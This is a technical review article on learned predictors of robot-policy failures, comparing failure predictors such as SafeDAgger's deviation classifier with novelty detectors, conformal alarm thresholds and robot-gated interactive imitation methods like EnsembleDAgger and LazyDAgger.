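# Learned Predictors of a Robot Policy's Own Failures

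## Predicting failure and detecting novelty

Many robots now run on learned policies, which are functions, usually neural networks, that turn the robot's observations into actions. Nobody can list in advance all the ways these policies fail, so researchers often run a second model beside the policy to raise an alarm. The second model outputs a score, and a switching rule uses that score to determine the response, which can be to stop the robot, hand control to a person or start a simpler backup controller.

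The second model comes in two main kinds. A failure predictor trains on the past errors of a policy or a vision system, and its score estimates how likely that system is to err now or soon. A novelty detector trains without failure labels, and its score measures how much a new input differs from its training data. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. It is not obvious which kind works better when the robot encounters a new object, room or task, and the arguments for each depend on how policies learn.

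### How small errors compound

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning. An expert, either a person or a well-informed controller, performs the task, and the policy learns to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. The simplest version, behavior cloning, is supervised learning on pairs of observations and actions.

A policy's actions determine its next observations. A slightly wrong steering angle puts a car nearer the verge than the expert ever drove. The training data contain no example of that position, so the next action is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further out. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) describes this as a mismatch between the states the expert can reach and those the learned policy can reach. The expert's set is small because a good driver avoids states that tend to end in a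 crash, so an imperfect imitator soon leaves it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps, each costing at most 1. Then the total cost J satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

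The bound grows with the square of T because the policy may never recover from its first mistake. In that case, a mistake at step t spoils every step after it, and adding up those losses gives roughly εT²/2. If a policy errs once in 1,000 steps on a 100-step task, isolated errors would spoil 0.1 steps on average, while unrecoverable ones would spoil about 5. The bound is 10.

Ross and colleagues address this with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with behavior cloning. The policy then acts, perhaps with the expert taking some of the actions, and the expert labels every state the policy reaches with the action it should have taken. A new policy is trained on the old data and the new labels together, and the cycle repeats. Over the rounds, the training set gains more of the states that the policy's mistakes lead to. With enough rounds, the extra cost falls from T²ε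 to about uTε, where ε is now the error on states the learned policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can recover in a few steps, u is a small constant. When a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass, u can grow with T, and the advantage disappears.

Later theory suggests that errors compound less when states and actions are discrete, and that a different training loss may be enough to remove the penalty for long tasks, according to the summary in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). But robot arms and cars mostly have continuous actions, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can then grow exponentially with task length even when the physical system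 is stable. Expert data that cover the relevant states well avoid this problem, which fits the idea behind DAgger. Many experiments report gains from DAgger, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that they typically don't separate its effect from that of the training loss.

DAgger also requires a lot of work from the expert, who must label every state it collects. Zhang and Cho point out that a human driver steers badly when the car doesn't respond to the wheel, and gets tired quickly. Their system, SafeDAgger, therefore adds a model that predicts where the expert would disagree with the policy.

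### Three training targets

A failure predictor needs labelled examples of error, and researchers have used at least three different meanings of the word.

Deviation is the distance between the policy's action and the expert's action in the same state. Zhang and Cho use the squared distance,

d(s) = ‖policy's action in s − expert's action in s‖²

and turn it into a yes-or-no label by asking whether it exceeds a fixed threshold. Only the expert can supply this label, but it is available at any step, including in runs that end well. Its weakness is that distance from the expert is not the same as danger. As Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, note, a robot can often pass an obstacle on the left or the right, or grasp an object from the side or above. A policy that goes right deviates a lot from an expert who went left, and nothing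 is wrong. In the other direction, a few millimetres can ruin a grasp.

Task failure is a label for the outcome of a whole rollout, meaning one recorded attempt at the task. A person can assign it by checking whether the cup ended up on the shelf, and in a simulator a program does so automatically. The label doesn't show when things went wrong. For that, someone has to mark the failure onset, the moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or a person would step in. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) uses a rule to mark onsets in failed simulated rollouts of OpenVLA. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The rule sets the onset at the first wrong object, drop or stall flagged by an automatic check, or at the time limit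 if no check flagged anything. Nobody reviewed these events by hand, so some onsets may well be wrong.

Perception error is the gap between what a vision system reports and what is there, such as a missed obstacle. Human annotators can label these errors, as can a second sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures distances the camera system had to estimate. This labeling requires neither an expert driver nor a failed task. However, the labels don't show how much each error matters to the task. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) imagine a delivery drone whose detector misses an unfamiliar bird far away and then a nearby tree. Both are perception errors, but missing the tree is far more likely to lead to a collision.

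### Two novelty detectors

Novelty detectors need a way to measure the distance between inputs. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because a small camera movement changes nearly all of them. Many detectors therefore compare embeddings, the vectors of internal activations with which a network represents its inputs.

The first method that recurs in this literature is the Mahalanobis distance. Write z for the embedding of the new input x, μ for the average embedding of the training data and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how far the embeddings spread in each direction. The score is

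m(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ rescales each direction by its normal spread. A displacement of 3 units counts as 9 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 1 where it is 3. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the score for image classifiers. It uses a separate μ for each class and a shared Σ, and the score is the distance to the nearest class. In one comparison, the threshold was set so that 95% of normal images passed. The full method, which adds some refinements to the basic distance, caught 90.9% of images from a different dataset, while the best earlier method caught 45.6%. A robot policy has no classes, but *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version that ignores class labels does about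 as well, so using a single mean loses little accuracy.

Random network distillation works quite differently. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, invented it to reward game-playing programs for reaching new places. It uses two networks. The target, g, has random weights that never change. The predictor, f, trains to reproduce g's output on the data seen so far. The score is the remaining error:

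r(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

The target's output is useful, even though it has no meaning of its own, because f can match it only on inputs like those it was trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained f on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and the error on new images of that other digit fell as its share of the training set grew.

A good enough predictor might copy g everywhere, and then nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues concede that such a predictor exists, since g itself is one, but reply that standard training did not find it in their test. They also note that prediction error can be high for other reasons, such as a random target or a predictor too limited to represent the target. Using a fixed target that f can represent removes both of these causes. Imperfect training can still raise the error, so a high score does not always mean the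 input is new. Römer and colleagues compute this error on the policy's own embeddings, with a predictor trained only on successful rollouts.

### Familiar failures and unfamiliar successes

Both formulas measure how unfamiliar a situation is. How well they predict failure depends on how closely unfamiliarity and failure are correlated, which a table of invented but plausible numbers illustrates. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails in 10% of the 700 familiar situations and 40% of the 300 unfamiliar ones.

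| | Succeeds | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Unfamiliar | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector would flag all 300 unfamiliar rollouts and no others. Its hit rate, the share of failed rollouts that trigger an alarm, would be 120 out of 190, or 63%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of successful rollouts that trigger one, would be 180 out of 810, or 22%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of successful rollouts that don't trigger an alarm, so it would be (0.63 + 0.78) / 2, or about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 81% of the time.

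The detector already sorts familiar from unfamiliar situations without error, so no improvement to it can raise the balanced accuracy above 0.70. That figure would fall, however, if the policy got better at handling new situations. If the robot failed in only 20% of them, the same detector would catch 60 of 130 failures and wrongly flag 240 of 870 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.59.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, ran the equivalent experiment on image classifiers. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. They used 27 collections of outside images and two network designs. Where the outside images showed objects the classifier had no label for, every alarm was correct, because the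 classifier could not be right. Even so, the median detector missed more than 7% of all errors. It did worse on images with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and on images tampered with to fool the network.

The same study shows that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. As the images grew brighter in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nobody can say at which step the images became unfamiliar, yet all the results in the table depend on which step is chosen as the cutoff.

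Robots show the same pattern, though not on every task. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested detectors on a simulated box-closing task in which the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts with unfamiliar box sizes. Three detectors that compared embeddings with those from successful rollouts flagged every one of these rollouts, so they could not distinguish failures from successes. A detector of the same type did well on another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, because unfamiliar states and failures happened to coincide there.

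### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most detectors output a graded score. ROC-AUC summarises such a score without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Some researchers compute ROC-AUC over single time steps instead of whole rollouts, and the two results are not comparable.

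A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations, and it distinguished the steps shortly before a failure from other steps with a ROC-AUC of 0.972. They then set an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores on undisturbed rollouts, and the alarm went off 3.32 times per rollout. This isn't so surprising, since one step in twenty can exceed that threshold, or ten steps in a 200-step rollout.

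The constant conformal threshold avoids this by counting rollouts. It is calculated from the maximum score in each of n successful rollouts, sorted from smallest to largest. For a target false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the maximum at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 50 successes and a 10% target, that position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest maximum. If a new successful rollout's maximum is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 51, it lands above the threshold in 5 cases out of 51, or 9.8%. With only ten successes, the number Agia had for a real chair-pushing task, no finite threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

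"Equally likely to take any place" is the assumption of exchangeability, which means that the calibration rollouts and the new one could swap places without changing the odds. Steps within one rollout don't satisfy it, since a car that starts a trip in rain will probably have rain for the next hour. This is another reason to treat the rollout as the unit. Whole rollouts can satisfy the assumption as long as the robot, the policy and the mix of situations stay the same. Moving to a new kitchen breaks it, and so does calibrating on the rollouts that trained the detector, because the scores of those rollouts tend to be too low. In Agia's box-closing test, the three detectors that compare embeddings had thresholds at the 95th percentile of 50 familiar successes, and their false-alarm rate on unfamiliar successes was 100%. Several other detectors in that test, with thresholds set the same way,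 stayed at 15% or below, so the damage depends on the score.

The guarantee also covers only successful rollouts. A detector with random scores would satisfy it while missing about 90% of failures, and Agia notes that any guarantee about catching failures would require failed rollouts for calibration too. An alarm raised after a failure begins is too late to prevent it. Failed rollouts also often run longer than successful ones, which by itself can raise a maximum or running total of the scores.

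### The argument in principle

The case for predicting failure directly rests on the alarm's purpose, which is to catch a particular model's errors. Sinha and colleagues separate two ideas that are both often called "out-of-distribution": a shift in the data, and the limited competence of a particular model, which can be wrong on rare inputs even when the test data match the training data exactly. Only the second depends on which model is running. Guérin and colleagues formalize this by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. An ideal monitor flags everything outside that set, so two models trained on the same data generally need different monitors. A failure predictor can learn such differences from the record of errors, whereas a novelty detector picks them up only indirectly, if it uses the policy's own embeddings.

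Guérin and colleagues' argument is about how to grade a monitor. All six monitors they compared train without a set of failures, so their evidence doesn't settle the matter in favor of failure predictors, as people sometimes think. They came closest to using error labels when, before fitting one monitor, they removed the training images that the classifier got wrong. This raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and hardly changed the share of alarms that were correct. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) restate the distinction between predicting failure and detecting novelty for systems that find the runway during landing. They treat novelty as a rough proxy for error but keep both kinds of monitor as complements.

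The main worry about a failure predictor is that, like the policy, it is a network trained on a finite set of examples and has to extrapolate in new situations. Mahato and Ren trained their classifier on rollouts in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. When they shifted the camera image instead, its ROC-AUC on failed rollouts fell from 0.972 to 0.689. The classifier had learned more than to recognise the rectangle, but it lost most of its advantage over chance. Both figures come from one policy, five tasks and matched starting positions, and the first may overstate how well the method works. Zhang and Cho are more optimistic because telling safe states from unsafe ones may be simpler than driving, and even a rule as crude as "crowded road or empty road" could work fairly well. This seems plausible where failures share a visible cause, but it is less reassuring when a new failure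 resembles nothing in the training data.

A predictor trained on failures also needs examples of them. Römer and colleagues argue that producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that real environments allow too many kinds of failure for anyone to collect examples of each. The danger is a weaker objection in research settings, because policies there often fail without being provoked. OpenVLA failed 43 of Mahato and Ren's 100 undisturbed rollouts. The objection becomes stronger as robots improve. Sinha and colleagues observe that a system fit for deployment fails extremely rarely, even though its learned components often err. That favors perception error and deviation as training targets, since both remain common after task failures become rare.

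Failure records also become outdated, because retraining the policy changes which situations it fails in. Zhang and Cho retrain their classifier after every policy update for this reason. A novelty detector that uses the policy's embeddings needs refitting as well, but it can be refitted using only new successes.

A failure predictor could be useful even if it doesn't extrapolate to unfamiliar situations. Suppose that, in the table of 1,000 rollouts, a predictor catches 80% of failures in familiar situations with a 10% false-alarm rate, and does no better than a coin toss in unfamiliar ones. It would catch 116 of the 190 failures and raise 153 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.71, which matches the perfect novelty detector, and any skill in unfamiliar situations would put it ahead.

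## SafeDAgger: a classifier that predicts deviation from the expert

Zhang and Cho designed SafeDAgger mainly to save the expert's time, and they measured the expert's workload by the number of states for which the expert is queried for an action. SafeDAgger's classifier predicts, without querying the expert, whether the policy's action is far from the one the expert would take. That prediction determines whether the policy or the expert steers the car and which states the expert labels.

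### From deviation to a yes-or-no label

The classifier's training target is the squared deviation d(s), which Zhang and Cho compute from the steering angle alone, on a scale from −1 to 1, ignoring the brake. A threshold τ turns it into a label:

y(s) = 1 ("safe") if d(s) ≤ τ

y(s) = 0 ("unsafe") if d(s) > τ

Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. If the expert steers at 0.10, the state is safe when the policy steers at 0.14 (a squared difference of 0.0016) and unsafe when it steers at 0.16 (0.0036). They chose the threshold by looking at the first policy's errors, so that about a fifth of its training examples would be unsafe (the exact share was 22.3%). "Unsafe" therefore means that the steering error is among the policy's larger ones, and the label doesn't directly measure the risk of a crash.

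The classifier outputs c(s), its estimated probability that the state is safe. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss over N states:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y(s) log c(s) + (1 − y(s)) log(1 − c(s)) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any state. If the classifier gives a safe state a 0.9 probability of being safe, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives an unsafe state the same probability, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. The loss penalizes a miss as much as an equally confident false alarm, although a miss usually does more harm on the road.

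### The algorithm line by line

The full procedure has twelve lines:

1. Record a dataset D₀ while the expert drives.
2. Record a second dataset, D_safe, also while the expert drives.
3. Train the first policy on D₀ by behavior cloning.
4. Compute the safe and unsafe labels for this policy on D_safe and D₀ together, and train the classifier on them.
5. Start a round of data collection.
6. Drive the car with a simple switching rule: the policy steers while the classifier's output is "safe", and the expert steers otherwise. Record the states as D′.
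7. Keep only the states in D′ that the classifier marked unsafe.
8. Add these states, with the expert's actions, to the policy's training data.
9. Train a new policy on the enlarged dataset.
10. Recompute the labels for the new policy on D_safe and the enlarged dataset, and retrain the classifier.
11. Return to line 5 until the chosen number of rounds is complete.
12. Output the last policy and the last classifier.

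Line 7 produces the savings because the expert supplies actions only for the states that the classifier marks unsafe. The expert is already driving in those states, so its driving actions serve as the labels. A human expert would also feel the car respond to the wheel, which DAgger doesn't allow. Line 10 needs no new queries because the expert's actions are already recorded and only the policy's actions have changed.

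Zhang and Cho say that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises over the rounds, because once τ exceeds every deviation, the method becomes ordinary DAgger with the policy always driving. This is true of line 6, which determines who drives, but not of line 7, which selects the states to keep. With τ that high, every state is labelled "safe", so no states in D′ would be kept if the classifier were correct. The policy would then get no new data, whereas DAgger would have the expert label every state. Zhang and Cho kept τ fixed in their experiments, so the problem doesn't affect their results.

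### States wrongly marked safe

Line 7 also makes the classifier's false alarms much easier to correct than its misses. After a false alarm, the expert takes over and supplies an action, and the state joins the training data. Line 10 then computes the true deviation, which is small, and gives the classifier a corrected label. After a miss, the policy keeps driving and line 7 discards the state. The expert never supplies an action for that state, so the algorithm has no record of the mistake.

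Suppose the policy starts to drift toward the verge in a bend, and the classifier detects this only 20 frames later. The expert steers back, and the policy gains examples of how to recover near the verge. But the 20 frames in which the drift began remain unlabelled, and training on them would have taught the policy not to drift and the classifier to react sooner.

The only direct protection against the classifier's misses is D_safe, where every state has an expert action regardless of the classifier's output. If the classifier misses an ordinary bend, similar bends in D_safe can correct it. But D_safe never grows, and because the expert was driving when it was recorded, it has few states that only a faulty policy would reach. A later version of the classifier might flag a state that an earlier one missed, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this. One repair would be for the expert to label a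 small random sample of the states marked safe. This would also give an estimate of the miss rate, which SafeDAgger otherwise cannot measure in the states its own policy visits.

### The driving experiment

Zhang and Cho tested the method in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator. They repainted the roads with lanes and used seven tracks for training and three for testing, with 40 other cars on each training track. The expert was a rule-based controller that read the exact positions of the cars from the simulator. According to Zhang's doctoral thesis, *End-to-end Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the expert stays in its lane until it gets too close to the car ahead. It then moves left if it can, otherwise right, and slows down if neither lane is free. Each car has a random top speed, so overtaking is common.

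The policy receives only a camera image of 160 by 72 pixels. Five convolutional layers process the image, and further layers output the steering angle and whether to brake. During training, the network also learns to predict ten facts about the scene, such as whether there is a lane to the left and how far away the next car is. Zhang and Cho found that this extra task improved the policy. The classifier takes the output of the last convolutional layer and passes it through two fully connected layers.

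SafeDAgger ran for three rounds and kept 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples after the selection in line 7. DAgger collected up to 390,000 examples per round, from which Zhang and Cho drew the same numbers at random, so both policies trained on equal amounts of data. The conference version, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (2017), reports that DAgger needed up to 39 times as many expert queries. That ratio applies to the last round. Over all three rounds, it is at most 1.17 million to 70,000, or about 17 to 1.

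Even 17 to 1 overstates the savings, because Zhang and Cho had the expert label every frame for DAgger and then discarded most of the labels at random. They could have drawn the random sample first and had the expert label only those frames, which would have required no more labels than SafeDAgger. The fairer comparison is between policies trained on the same number of examples, and SafeDAgger did better there too. Its policy improved faster in completed laps and damage, and after the third round it drove perfectly without help. Adding more ordinary expert driving did not achieve this. Zhang and Cho suspect that the selected examples form a kind of curriculum matched to the policy's current weaknesses. This is plausible, but SafeDAgger differed from DAgger both in which frames it kept and in who drove while collecting them, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

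The result most relevant to failure prediction comes from the first policy, trained only by behavior cloning before any of these rounds. It was unreliable alone, but when the classifier could hand control to the expert, the car drove perfectly on the three test tracks. The expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it.

These results are encouraging but limited. Each test covered at most three laps on each of three tracks. Zhang and Cho report how the combined system drove, but give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for the classifier. They also didn't test handing over to the expert at random 7% or 11% of the time, which would have shown how much of the success came from good timing and how much from having a near-perfect driver in control that often. I expect timing to matter a lot at sharp bends.

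The expert's share of the driving fell over SafeDAgger's rounds, and it fell more slowly for policies trained with DAgger. The drop probably reflects real improvement rather than a classifier that missed more unsafe states, because the policy's steering error also fell and the policy eventually managed to drive without the expert. Zhang concedes in the thesis that a classifier could in principle hand control to the expert most of the time, which would defeat the purpose of learning to drive. Zhang suggests lowering τ to prevent this, but by the thesis's own definition a lower τ marks more states unsafe, so the threshold would have to go up.

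The expert in these tests could also take over within a single frame, which a person can't do, so Zhang and Cho trained another classifier to predict the deviation one second ahead. They report a similar trend, without figures, and conclude that SafeDAgger is realistic for practical use. A car at 50 miles per hour travels about 22 meters in that time. In his chapter on lane following, Zhang allows six seconds for a human intervention, including taking the wheel, centering the car and restarting the automatic steering. One second of warning might be enough to alert a driver who is already watching the road, but it seems short for anyone else.

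### Does the classifier generalize better than the policy?

Zhang and Cho give two reasons why the classifier should cope with unseen states better than the policy does. One is that it trains on separate data. Separate data do show more accurately where the policy errs, because a policy's errors are usually smaller on examples it trained on than on new ones. But SafeDAgger doesn't keep the data separate. Lines 4 and 10 of the algorithm add the policy's own training examples to D_safe, and Zhang's thesis confirms that the experiments did this. The policy has already been trained to match the expert on those examples, so the better it fits them, the fewer unsafe labels they provide.

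More importantly, D_safe comes from the same kind of expert driving as D₀, so it has new samples of familiar states but few unfamiliar ones. Zhang and Cho did not test the effect of D_safe directly by training the classifier with and without it and comparing the hit rates on the test tracks.

Their other reason, that telling safe states from unsafe ones may be simpler than driving, is plausible. The classifier has to predict only the size of the policy's error, not its direction. It can learn that the policy steers badly in sharp bends without learning how to steer through them. Twenty example frames in the paper fit this idea. Zhang and Cho observe that the classifier seems to rely on the presence of other cars and the start of a sharp curve. It can't have relied on traffic alone, since the expert still drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads.

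A simple rule can still fail in a new place. If fog made the policy err on straight, empty roads, a rule based on cars and curves would miss those errors. The test tracks provide some evidence of generalization, because the ten tracks vary in surface, scenery and weather. But the simulator, the expert and the traffic rules were the same throughout, and the success on those tracks came from the classifier and the expert together.

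The classifier is also limited to what the policy's internal features represent, because it receives those features and not the image. In TORCS they represent lanes and cars well, partly because the policy was also trained to predict facts about them. That training does not reward features that would distinguish, say, a pedestrian from a roadside post. If the features are nearly the same for the two, the policy and the classifier will both fail. A classifier with its own image network would avoid this dependence, but it would have to learn everything from its own labels.

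It is also unknown how SafeDAgger compares with novelty detection. The conference version cites two earlier methods that decide when to query the expert by how far a state is from known ones. One is by Kim and Pineau, and the other, SHIV, estimates the boundary of the region covered by the training data. Zhang and Cho tested neither. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) came somewhat closer to such a comparison in *EnsembleDAgger*. They trained several policy networks and measured doubt by the variance of the networks' actions, which tends to be high where data are scarce. They report safer learning than with other DAgger variants on a simulated pendulum and running robot. However, disagreement between networks is not quite the same as novelty, and neither task involves driving from camera images.

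Later comparisons with "SafeDAgger" also need care, because the name doesn't always refer to a trained deviation classifier. *ASkDAgger* (2025), a method for teaching robots skills interactively, includes a SafeDAgger baseline that replaces the classifier with the policy's own value estimates. It justifies this with a passage in which Zhang and Cho compare their classifier to a value function, which gives the reward a policy can expect from a state onward. They suppose that a run earns a reward of 1 if the policy acts exactly like the expert and 0 otherwise. The value would then be the chance of matching the expert for the whole rest of the run, whereas the classifier's label covers a single moment. The two coincide only in special cases, so a poor result for the value-based baseline would be weak evidence about the original classifier.

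### Why deviation is not danger

In *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) refined SafeDAgger by replacing its yes-or-no classifier with one that also identifies the type of unsafe state: left, right or straight, at low or high speed. Their algorithm requests most of its expert labels for the types where the policy currently does worst. With 3,200 labels for each method, its mean deviation on three unseen simulated tracks was 13%, 34% and 10% lower than SafeDAgger's. They did not report crashes, and the lower deviation means safer driving only to the extent that deviation tracks danger.

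*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 models in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and compared each model's steering error on recorded expert driving with the share of trips it completed. Among the better half of the models, tested in an unfamiliar town, the correlation between squared error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39. Absolute error correlated more strongly with success, at 0.61. Two models had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips.

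These figures concern averages over whole datasets, so they don't directly apply to an alarm that judges each frame. The model that always crashed made a large steering error in a turn, which a threshold could catch even though an average hides it. A more worrying result for SafeDAgger is that the correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added views from cameras pointing left and right, which resemble what a car sees after leaving the expert's path. Errors away from that path apparently predict driving success better, and D_safe contains few such states.

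In Zhang and Cho's setup, a policy can put the car in danger without any measured deviation from the expert. When a slower car is ahead and both neighboring lanes are blocked, the expert brakes and keeps steering straight. A policy that also steers straight but fails to brake has a steering deviation of zero, so the label is "safe" even though the car is about to hit the one in front. The classifier may still flag many such scenes because the policy often steers badly near other cars, but its labels do not train it to flag this one.

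Small errors can also add up. A constant steering offset of 0.04 can take a car off the road even though it is below the threshold in every frame. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related problem on a real UR5 robot arm, where policies that made coherent one-step predictions did not produce stable movements when they controlled the arm. Codevilla and colleagues tried adding up errors over time and were surprised to find that this did not improve the correlation with driving success.

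In other situations a large deviation is harmless, most obviously when several actions are equally good. The experiment mostly avoids this problem because the expert in TORCS always overtakes on the left if it can. Human drivers pass on either side, and Zhang's thesis shows that this also causes trouble for the policy. A policy trained to minimize squared error learns the average of left and right, which takes it straight into the car ahead. A large deviation is a good warning in that case, but a false alarm when the policy simply picks the other side.

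Deviation can even fall because something has gone badly wrong. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert simply goes straight, which is very easy to imitate. A method that counts disagreements with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff. The paper proposes AggreVaTe, which also takes into account how bad the consequences of each action are. Zhang and Cho note that their classifier could be combined with AggreVaTe, but leave this for future work.

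The consequences of an error also depend on where it happens. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to robot arms' actions in twelve simulated tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. In a task of hanging up a tool, the gap clearly grew in 31% of the demonstrated states, fast enough to at least double over 24 steps, and clearly shrank in 1%. In a task of lifting an object, it grew in 21% of states and shrank in none. Growth was much more common over the first eight steps, after which the gap tended to level off.

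A fixed τ allows the same deviation in open space as during a delicate insertion. Goyal also trained a model to predict from camera images and the robot's joint readings whether a small error would grow or shrink. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 on tasks with enough examples of both outcomes, excluding states where the outcome was unclear. A deviation classifier could in principle use such predictions to apply a stricter threshold where errors grow. Even then, a growing deviation isn't necessarily a failure, since the arm may be taking another workable path.

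## LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger: when to ask for help and when to hand back control

Several later systems, like SafeDAgger, have the robot trigger the handover to an expert, but they change the signal behind the request or the rule that ends the expert's turn. Researchers call these methods robot-gated. In human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to step in. Robot-gated systems are relevant to failure prediction because some of the experiments compare a learned estimate of deviation or failure with a measure of novelty on the same task.

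### Disagreement as a measure of doubt

SafeDAgger applies the same deviation threshold everywhere. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) criticize this as too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. Their method also uses the policy's uncertainty. They train the policy with dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and leave dropout on while the robot runs. Repeated queries with the same observation then give slightly different actions, which should cluster where training data are plentiful and scatter where they are scarce. The policy may act only if a large enough share of the sampled actions, for example six of ten, falls within a distance τ of the expert's action. A policy whose average action matches the expert's but whose samples scatter widely would pass SafeDAgger's test and fail this one.

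Menda and colleagues measured safety by the reward that the policy and the expert earned together during training. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DropoutDAgger kept this reward at the expert's level even with noisy observations, whereas SafeDAgger's rule lowered it. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since a grid search selected a τ of 0.3 for DropoutDAgger and 0.6 for SafeDAgger.

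EnsembleDAgger, from the same group a year later, replaces the samples from one network with several separately trained networks. The policy may act only if two conditions hold:

‖average action of the networks − expert's action‖² ≤ τ

variance of the networks' actions ≤ χ

Menda and colleagues call these the discrepancy rule and the doubt rule. The doubt rule relies on the assumption that experts stay far from danger, so states unlike those in the expert's data are probably closer to danger.

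They tested each rule alone on an inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from every position. In one test, both rules let the policy act in the same share of all states. Under the doubt rule, these states lay around the ones the expert had labelled. Under the discrepancy rule they were scattered, because the policy and the expert sometimes chose similar actions by chance, often in dangerous places. In another test, with fixed thresholds and 30 repetitions, the doubt rule always kept the pendulum in the region from which the expert could recover, while under the discrepancy rule it left that region at both thresholds tried. This second comparison somewhat favours the doubt rule, because the discrepancy rule let the policy act in many times more states, but training with the doubt rule also produced the better policy.

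The results on HalfCheetah were similar. For the same loss of joint reward, the doubt rule produced a better policy than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules together always improved the joint reward, but it improved the policy at only one of five settings, and only slightly.

Menda and colleagues compared their methods with the true deviation, not with SafeDAgger's classifier, which can only approximate it. On these two tasks, a novelty signal therefore did better than a perfect deviation predictor would have. But computing the true deviation requires the expert's action at every step, which SafeDAgger's classifier avoids. Menda and colleagues also concede that the doubt rule treats familiar states as safe. It can fail at "bottlenecks", where the expert often has to pass close to danger, so the policy has seen many dangerous states.

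### LazyDAgger: fewer and longer interventions

LazyDAgger keeps the deviation classifier and changes what happens once the expert has taken over. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, start from the cost of interruptions. Someone who has to stop other work, walk over to a robot and understand its situation pays for every handover, however short the intervention. They define the expert's burden as

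B = L × C + D

where C is the number of handovers in either direction, D is the number of actions the expert performs, and L is the time one handover takes, measured in actions. If L is 5, ten interventions of two actions each cost 5 × 20 + 20 = 120. Two interventions of ten actions each cost 5 × 4 + 20 = 40.

SafeDAgger tends to produce many short interventions. It uses the same classifier and threshold in both directions, so control can flicker between robot and human when the score hovers near the threshold. One overconfident prediction is also enough to end an intervention early. LazyDAgger changes the switching rule in two ways:

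- Control passes to the expert when the classifier predicts a deviation above β_H.
- Control returns to the policy when the true deviation falls below β_R, which is normally set lower than β_H.

During an intervention, the expert is already acting, so the system can measure the true deviation by computing what the policy would have done. The gap between the two thresholds is like the one in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions before the robot executes them, but records the original actions as training labels. The robot then passes through more states near where it had trouble, and the expert demonstrates how to recover from them.

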